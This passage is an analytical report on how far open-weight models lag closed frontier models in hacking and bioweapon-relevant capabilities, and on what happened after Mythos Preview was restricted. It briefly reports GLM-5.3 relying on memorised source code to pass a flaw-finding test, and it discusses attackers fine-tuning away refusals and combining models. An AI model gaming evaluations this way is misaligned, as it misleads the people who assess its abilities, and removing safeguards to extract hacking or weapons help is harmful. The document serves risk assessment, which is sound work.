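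In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by about four months in hacking and six months overall. This reversed the pattern in CAISI's earlier evaluations, where hacking had been a weak point for Chinese models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in other skills depends partly on the model. An attacker can choose the open model that is best at hacking, even if another is better overall, so the lag that matters for a restriction is that model's lag in hacking.

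The choice of tests may also have made GLM-5.2's hacking lag look short compared with its general lag. Its poor result on PortBench, the private software translation test, counts towards the general lag but not the hacking lag. The two hacking tests for which CAISI reported new scores, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, are public, so developers can prepare for them. There is no sign that Z.ai did, though, and it published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2.

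### Why Epoch AI found the opposite

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index called the Cyber ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. The highest-scoring open model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places six to seven months behind the frontier. On the general index, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months for January to May. At first sight, open models are two or three months further behind on hacking than in general.

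Much of that difference comes from Epoch AI counting back from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Those two models came out in March and April, six to seven months before October. But GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, almost six months after GPT-5.4 and about four months after GPT-5.5. CAISI's four-month lag for GLM-5.2 is also measured from the open model's release, so the two estimates of the hacking lag differ less than they first appear to.

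Epoch AI's general figure of four months also comes from its lenient 5% rule. Its stricter rule, which uses best estimates, gives six months. The published Cyber ECI comparison appears to use best estimates too, so six months is the fairer figure to compare with the six to seven months for hacking. The difference is then a month at most, and some models' scores on the index come from only a few tests.

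The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. The benchmarks in the Cyber ECI mostly measure exploit-building, while CAISI's hacking scale also includes capture-the-flag problems, which are security puzzles like those in hacking contests. GLM-5.2 was much closer to the frontier on the puzzles. It scored 39% on CTF-Archive, about 60% of Mythos Preview's score, and 21% on ExploitBench, about 37% of Mythos Preview's score. An index that gives more weight to exploits will therefore tend to put open models further behind.

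Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates of the general lag differ for a similar reason. PortBench probably lengthens CAISI's estimate, while Epoch AI's index draws on many more tests, including the kind of public tests on which open models do well. Epoch AI and CAISI therefore disagree at least as much about the general lag as about the lag for hacking.

| Evaluator | Open model | Hacking lag (months) | General lag (months) |
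|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 | – |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 on narrow tasks, almost 7 on ranges | – |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 on narrow tasks, at least 7 on "The Last Ones" | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 (4 to 6 at release) | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule (January to May) |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 on ranges, from the release of the weights | – |

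None of these figures fully captures the effect of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A jump like that can make open models take much longer to catch up. If they had been five months behind and kept improving at the old rate, they would need about twelve months to match Mythos Preview, until spring 2027. On the Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 was still five points short of Mythos Preview in October. On AISI's newer ranges, however, an open model reached the level of Mythos 5 well before then. How long a restriction stays effective therefore depends on which hacking skill it covers.

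### Finding flaws

The gap looks smallest on the CyberGym benchmark. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). If those scores are right, there was no gap on this test in August.

But the scores probably make GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% in April, so the best closed models had gained less than a point since then. They improved quickly on other hacking tests over the same months, which suggests that CyberGym had become too easy to separate the leaders. GLM-5.3's score is good evidence that by August it had reached the level of April's best closed model, but much weaker evidence that it was as good as Mythos 5.

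In CyberGym's main task, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out, this is different from finding flaws, although people often describe CyberGym as a test of that. Finding a new flaw is harder, partly because most apparent discoveries turn out not to be new flaws. The paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 crashes that led to only nine confirmed new flaws after people checked them by hand.

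The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a task closer to real discovery: finding flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source programs. When Irregular reviewed successful runs, it found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Having the original program in memory makes it easier to spot what someone has changed.

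In some runs the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the model didn't necessarily fail to find 80% of the flaws by itself. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so it isn't clear that the problem makes the lag look shorter. But it makes success rates on well-known programs a poor guide to how a model would do on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

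Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. This suggests the company's models are useful for finding vulnerabilities in real software, but the count doesn't show how serious the flaws are or how many a closed model would have found in the same programs.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 showed relevant skills in vulnerability research but did not prove that an attacker could do harm with what it found. Irregular had seen the same with GLM-5.2.

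### Building exploits

The score gap is much wider on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

The test checks for 16 signs of progress on each flaw. The least advanced include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The most advanced is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI reports the share of all these signs that a model shows, so a model can get a respectable score without building a complete exploit.

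In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% in a joint assessment of cyberattack ability by UK AISI and CAISI, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 earned about 42% as many marks as the leaders, but it didn't produce a complete exploit in any of the 41 tasks. That doesn't prove it can never succeed, but a model with a success rate above about 7% would usually have produced at least one. The assessment was preliminary, and an attacker who spent weeks adapting the model might have done better. Even so, if a closed model refused someone this kind of exploit in late July, they probably couldn't have got it from Kimi K3 either.

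GLM-5.3 was much stronger. Z.ai announced it in August with a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, it completed 130 tasks in runs of up to six hours, and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai reported these figures itself, but it seems unlikely to have understated its own model's performance, so they are fairly good evidence that a large gap remained.

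Independent testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a big step forward. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Fasano and colleagues also tested the model for Anthropic and found that it can build complete exploits by itself. Lee reached the same conclusion with flaws in Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*.

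The lag in months is harder to estimate. In July CAISI measured 57% on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5, both April models. If Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 were comparable, that model would fall between them and would have been four to five months behind when its weights were due. But CAISI had rewritten the test for its own software, and the settings may have differed in other ways. Even the two government assessments gave GLM-5.2 different scores, 21% and 24%.

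If that rough estimate is right, the lag for exploit building was not longer than for other kinds of hacking. The score gap was much wider because closed models had improved very quickly. Mythos 5 arrived about two months after Mythos Preview and reportedly scored about 20 points higher.

If a restriction's only aim was to stop attackers from building complete exploits with AI, it failed within about five months of Mythos Preview's launch, because open models could build them by then. A restriction that moves with the frontier could still keep part of its benefit. Restricting Mythos 5 would keep about 47%, assuming that harm is proportional to the number of ExploitGym tasks a model can complete, everyone who is refused switches to GLM-5.3, older tools are useless and monitoring catches nothing. If those users had switched to Kimi K3 instead, and only arbitrary code execution caused harm,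 the restriction would have kept all of its benefit.

The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 lagged so far at building exploits. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), but Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks. A developer who distilled Claude would therefore get many examples of good programming but few of good exploits. The wide gap on ExploitBench fits this explanation, because the institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards turned off, so the results include skills that the public can't easily access.

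Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from later training, during which the hacking skills emerged. If that is accurate, a developer can make a model much better at building exploits without access to a stronger model's exploits, so a lack of such examples can't hold open developers back for long.

### Carrying out a long attack

Until April 2026, no model had completed "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview then did it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Kimi K3 completed it once in ten runs in July, so the first success by an open model came only three to four months after the first by any model.

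Kimi K3's average run was less impressive, reaching step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had averaged 16 steps in earlier AISI tests. By that measure, Kimi K3 was only slightly better than a model that was almost six months old when Kimi K3's weights were due.

Closed models were also becoming more reliable. By the time of the joint assessment, one of the two best had completed the range in six of its ten runs and the other in seven of ten.

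Other tests of long attacks show open models improving quickly from almost nothing. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model must choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model had scored zero. By October 2026 GLM-5.3 had completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. That suggests a longer lag than AISI found, but it is only a rough guide because it doesn't compare the models' scores. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

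The strongest evidence that open models have kept up comes from AISI's December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI built three new ranges with better security than "The Last Ones" and ran Mythos 5 on them for comparison. Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
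| Doing Life | A small company network with basic protections; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 runs completed; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs completed; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Similar, but with stronger protections; the model starts outside with no password | 1 of 10 runs completed | None completed; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

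Mythos 5 came out in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about four and a half months later, or almost five months counting to the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap it measured in July had "broadly held". Open models had therefore reproduced much of the spring's jump in about the usual time, an outcome AISI had been unwilling to predict in July.

The results can't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, or even that the two are equally good. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed runs, and the two models had similar averages. But AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

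AISI also didn't test exploit building this time, so its results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at hacking in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor got halfway through "The Last Ones" on average but could not build a single complete exploit on ExploitBench. An attacker could also combine open models, for example by planning an attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro and building the exploits with GLM-5.3, and tests of one model at a time would miss this.

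Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If so, the model still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges, possibly because a long attack depends heavily on general skills such as keeping to a plan, using tools and recovering from mistakes. Moonshot describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of areas of work, which could have strengthened those skills without any hacking examples. However, AISI tested the two models on different ranges, so its results don't show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3.

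The ranges are also easier than many real targets. They have no defenders who respond to an attack, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and no cloud services. AISI deliberately left a way through both versions of Doing Life. The results are therefore better evidence of what open models can do to a small, poorly watched network than of what they can do to a bank.

Open models still trail the frontier on Zero Energy, where AISI left no such opening. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts. AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

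## Is the lag longer for biological and chemical weapons risks?

There is too little public evidence to say whether the lag is longer. On questions about laboratory virology, the few scores that allow a comparison put the best open models anywhere from roughly level with closed models to a few months behind. These scores don't suggest a longer lag than for hacking. But the tests mostly measure knowledge, and much of the difficulty of building a biological weapon is practical.

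AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI have each published a lag for hacking, but none of them appears to have published one for biology or chemistry. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them than US models did, but CAISI scored only compliance and level of detail, not accuracy. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 focused on hacking.

### Why so little is public

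Most leading developers now run their own biosecurity tests and keep them private, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biology questions models should refuse. Meta, for example, ran two sets of private biology tests, as well as public ones, on its open coding model CWM. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. Measuring a lag would require running the same tests on another company's model, which outsiders can't do with private tests. The secrecy is reasonable, since some of the questions are hazardous in themselves and developers could train on any that became public.

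Biology answers are also harder to grade than hacking ones. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but an expert has to write each biology question, and often another has to check the answer. Epoch AI had about fifteen hacking benchmarks to combine into an index, while public comparisons in biology rely on a handful of tests, several of them from one nonprofit, SecureBio.

Refusals can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because counting them as wrong answers understates what closed models can do. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on one of SecureBio's tests, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio also reports scores for only the questions a model answered, but those may be easier or harder than the rest. It got a cleaner result for GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026, before release, with the biology filter on OpenAI's service turned off.

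### What the tests measure

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. Many are about why an experiment went wrong. The test covers methods that could be used for medicine or misused, and leaves out openly hazardous material. A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), has the same kind of questions about the pathogens that a panel of experts considered most worrying.

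Other tests give the model a written laboratory protocol and ask it to find or explain a mistake. For one of these, OpenAI asked biologists with PhDs to write down protocols they had used that were not available online, so no developer could have trained on them. It kept 52 protocols, with three questions on each, and had 12 other experts answer some of the questions for comparison.

Models now do very well on such questions. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on its private question set, and it says frontier models have since far surpassed them. In April, GPT-5.5 scored higher on VCT than every expert who had taken it, though experts often answered only some of the questions. These results don't mean the models could replace a virologist, because a model that can explain why a cell culture died may still be unable to teach a beginner to keep one alive.

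Trials with novices test more directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Researchers give one group of inexperienced people a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do at a harmless task that needs skills similar to those used in weapon-making. The difference is the model's uplift, or how much it raises a user's chance of success compared with the next best tool. These trials are slow, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. Studying displacement would also require a third group using an open model, and nobody appears to have published such a trial.

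Without that evidence, it is hard to know what a high test score implies, and developers have drawn different conclusions from similar scores. *BioTIER* notes that Anthropic treats Claude Opus 4.8 as plausibly able to help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, which it reserves for models that could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model SecureBio tested that beat every expert on VCT, but Google DeepMind placed it below its equivalent threshold, although it took precautions anyway.

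### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most careful public comparison of open and closed models in biology is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025), written when OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Developers had usually tested open models as released, by checking how often they refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what an attacker could do after retraining the model, so Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, as an attacker might.

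They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it still did about as well on general tests. Then they trained it further on biology problems while letting it browse the web.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that rarely refused, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead only on the test built from unpublished protocols. On SecureBio's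 tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with browsing.

On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss was a little under four months behind o3, which came out in April 2025. The lag was longer on most of OpenAI's own tests, where even the retrained model had not caught up with o3. These lags are in about the same range as most estimates of the general lag in 2025. They may not be typical, though, because a leading closed developer built gpt-oss with its own methods, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly Moonshot or Z.ai could reach the same level.

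The study's main weakness as a measure of the lag is that Wallace and colleagues applied their full fine-tuning procedure only to gpt-oss. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the other open models could do in the worst case. They also had fairly little specialist training data, and thought more pre-training on biology might have made gpt-oss more dangerous. The best open model in an attacker's hands could therefore have been closer to the frontier than the results suggest.

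OpenAI decided to publish the weights. Its internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High", and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. Comparing the model with other open models was a sounder way to judge marginal risk than comparing it with closed models that refuse to help, because nobody could withdraw the open ones. But Wallace and colleagues shared the concern in the *International AI Safety Report* that small added risks can build up.

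The study also shows that testing a model only as released can be misleading. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts. Much of that change came from removing refusals rather than adding knowledge. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends judging open models by what a well-resourced user could get out of them, and treating them as dangerous at a lower released score than closed models.

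### What the 2026 scores show

Two sets of scores allow a rough comparison for 2026. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives November results for several open models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 56.4% | 50.5% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 60.7% | 60% |

On VCT, GLM-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.5, which had the best score of any model SecureBio had tested up to April. If the two scores are comparable, the open model had no lag behind GPT-5.5 on this test. But SecureBio scores models on both the full test and a text-only version, and GPT-5.5's 52.0% is for the full test, while the November figures may be for the text-only version. Even if both scores are for the full test, the 4.4-point difference is only about 14 questions.

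HPCT has no images, so comparing the models on it is safer. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was about three months old when Kimi K3's weights were due, so Kimi K3 was at least three months behind on this test. GLM-5.2, which came out sooner after GPT-5.5, was at least seven weeks behind. The lags could be longer, because an older closed model may have reached 60% well before GPT-5.5 did. The two sets of testers may also have used different settings, which could account for part of a four-point gap.

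Estimating the lag more precisely would require closed models' scores to rise steadily over time, and in biology they haven't. On SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, had scored 56.2% on the questions it did not refuse, and GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2%. When frontier scores are this flat, an open model that scores two points lower could be a month or most of a year behind.

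Open models' scores have been flat too. Kimi K3 got the same VCT score as Kimi K2.6, although it was far better at office work. On HPCT, the five best models in the November comparison were within one point of each other. Scores may be so similar because the models were all trained on much the same published literature, and because training a model to code or use tools adds little knowledge of viruses. If so, open developers could match closed ones on knowledge fairly easily, since the frontier is hardly moving.

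SaferAI reached a similar result using a different method. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, The Next Web reported. This finding also helps estimate how long open models take to reach a fixed capability that is restricted in frontier models. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5, it had probably passed ChatGPT Agent's level by its release in June 2026, so open models would have taken at most 11 months to get there. The estimate is loose because OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent that classification without being certain it was dangerous, and nobody has published scores for both models on the same biology tests.

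The gap looks wider on research work than on knowledge. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out the results of 25 biomedical studies that appeared after their training ended. The tasks are harmless, but they require a model to plan and carry out an analysis. With access to data and software tools, the best open model, GLM-5.3, solved 81% of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each solved 95% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93%. GLM-5.3 beat one closed model, GPT-6 Luna, which solved 75%. The benchmark included no older closed models, so the gap can't be converted into months, and it amounts to only three or four tasks out of 25. Still, it fits the pattern in other fields, where open models do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks than on questions.

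The lag for chemical weapons is unknown, because almost all of this evidence is about biology. OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one category of risk, but the tests in its gpt-oss study were biological. AISI has a private set of chemistry questions, on which experts average 48%, and reports that models' chemistry ability is quickly catching up with their biology ability. It has not published a separate chemistry score for open models. On CAISI's two public science tests, which include some chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored less than five points below GPT-5.5. But these tests use olympiad problems and graduate exam questions, which are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make weapons.

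### Could developers lengthen the lag by filtering training data?

The developer of an open-weight model could leave hazardous biology out of the training data, so that an attacker who removed the model's refusals would not gain that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of text that had been removed.

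The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, most of which developers add after the main training run, had withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Wallace and colleagues had found that browsing substantially improves models' results on biology tests. An attacker could therefore recover some of what filtering removes by connecting the model to the internet, but only if the material is online and the attacker can find it. The filtered models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters, and a model that size might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

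OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, and the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. This doesn't show that removing the dangerous parts would fail, because a fact that appears in thousands of papers will still appear in the half that remain. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous biosecurity material, but the comparison with o4-mini didn't test the effect of that filtering.

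Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. Few users of a general model need detailed virology, but building exploits takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training will be a harder test of filtering.

Even if filtering works on large models, it will lengthen the lag only if every leading open developer does it, since an attacker needs just one good unfiltered model. It also can't affect weights that are already public. GLM-5.2 will be able to answer the same virology questions in 2030 as it can today, so filtering can only delay abilities that current open models lack. Scores on virology questions are rising slowly, so there may be little book knowledge left to delay. Filtering could do more to delay later abilities, such as guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

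### Specialised biology models

Comparisons of chatbots leave out models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein structures. ProteinMPNN, for example, proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into a given shape. Its developers published the weights, as academic groups in biology often do. Where the leading tool is open, there is no lag, and restricting chatbots doesn't limit access to it.

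The Arc Institute published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, but left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* took the same approach with text. Virus genomes are in public databases, so a skilled user could try to train the model on them afterwards.

Specialised models are hard for non-experts to use, so it matters whether chatbots can help them do so. SecureBio's ABLE test gives a chatbot nine tasks from a protein design project, in which it has to choose suitable specialised tools, run them and judge the results. SecureBio found GPT-5.5 about as good as other frontier models after allowing for refusals, but GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks that the result is uncertain. It sometimes refused and then gave much of the answer anyway.

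SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of the model. They judged that its caution about practical details would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan research and use design tools. An open chatbot whose user had trained away its refusals would lack that caution. The relevant lag is how long open chatbots take to match closed ones at operating specialised tools. ABLE could measure this lag if SecureBio published results for the leading open chatbots alongside the closed ones.

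Closed developers are starting to build specialised models of their own. OpenAI offers a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, only to vetted partners, including some who work on biodefence, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). Anthropic put the same kind of restriction on Mythos Preview. Without public scores for GPT-Rosalind and a competing open-weight model on the same tasks, outsiders can't judge how long restricting GPT-Rosalind will keep its capabilities out of general reach.

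### Longer, shorter or unknown?

On the kind of knowledge VCT and HPCT test, the lag is probably no longer than for hacking, and it could be shorter. Estimates range from zero to a few months, compared with four to seven months for most hacking tests. Open models seem further behind on research that takes many steps, but nobody has measured by how long. The lag is unknown for hands-on help to a novice, which matters most for weapons, because the trials that could measure it don't include open models.

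The value of restricting frontier models depends on what stops people from making biological weapons. If the main obstacle is hands-on lab skill that no chatbot can teach, closed models add little danger, so restricting them prevents little. If the obstacle is knowing how to fix a failed experiment, open models already offer almost as much help as GPT-5.5 did in April, so having closed models refuse such questions now prevents very little. If the obstacle is putting a long project together, restrictions keep most of their value, because closed models still seem to have a clear lead there.

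## What happened when open models approached a restricted capability?

Defenders had 143 days between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could build exploits almost as well. In the open-source software that outsiders can track, defenders found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. Nobody appears to have traced a major attack to GLM-5.3, but attacks that use downloaded weights are hard to trace.

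### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). About 50 organisations had access at first (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). On 9 June the company released the related Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to start with selected launch partners, in language that echoed Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. The German site KIberblick reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

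| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for vetted defenders only | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its analysis of GLM-5.3 | 175 |
| 6 October | Anthropic widens vetted access to its models | 182 |
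| 30 October | Epoch AI reports its Firefox experiment | 206 |

The head start is 129 days if it ends with the model's announcement and 143 if it ends with the release of the weights, which is the more suitable endpoint for the displacement argument. The 14-day difference comes from Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but most organisations need longer to patch a flaw.

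Even 143 days can be too short to fix a software flaw and install the fix. A slow fix and a typical installation can together take almost six months, so a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day could have stayed open until early October, five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

Most defenders did not get the full head start. Hundreds of organisations had access to Mythos Preview by June, but everyone else had to wait for Fable 5, whose guardrails often blocked legitimate security work. Anthropic widened its vetting programme only on 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights came out. Two days later it opened a scanning service to any open-source project that asked. Attackers may have had a capable model before small companies and volunteer maintainers did.

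The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers in the October programme. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malware, the second adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and the third is for a few organisations that test safety systems. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. Its safeguards blocked all of them for an ordinary user and 46 for a user in the first tier. They blocked none in the second tier, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. So Anthropic responded to the spread of the capability by giving more defenders access while keeping the restriction for everyone else.

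### What defenders found, and what they fixed

By early June the first partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws, a figure Fasano and colleagues cite when describing the head start the project gave defenders. In October Anthropic raised its count to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high. Anthropic thinks this is an undercount because it surveyed only some of its partners, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

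Outsiders can't check most of this. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 93,450 new entries this year in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. That is fewer than the 129,000 flaws in Anthropic's count, and VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the entries to Anthropic. Anthropic's count could still be right, since a company that finds a flaw in its own software can often repair it without telling anyone. But nobody outside the programme knows how many of the 129,000 were serious or how many the partners have fixed.

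Outsiders can see results only for the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 findings, most of which no human had reviewed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the dashboard with VulnCheck's figures. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had published fixes for 629 of those findings, or about one in eight.

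VulnCheck gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes because it counts only the flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. The higher figure seems fairer because it includes flaws that maintainers repaired without ever replying to Anthropic, and those repairs keep users just as safe.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the best count of fixes near the end of the head start. On 8 September, eleven days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws and another 2,096 that maintainers had been told about but had not fixed. If the ledger missed as many fixes then as it did in November, the true number of fixes was several hundred. So most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were probably still unfixed when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

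Much of the delay came from checking. By 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic said it was short of people to validate the rest and sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Maintainers get the reports sooner this way, but they now have to do the checking, and many of them are volunteers.

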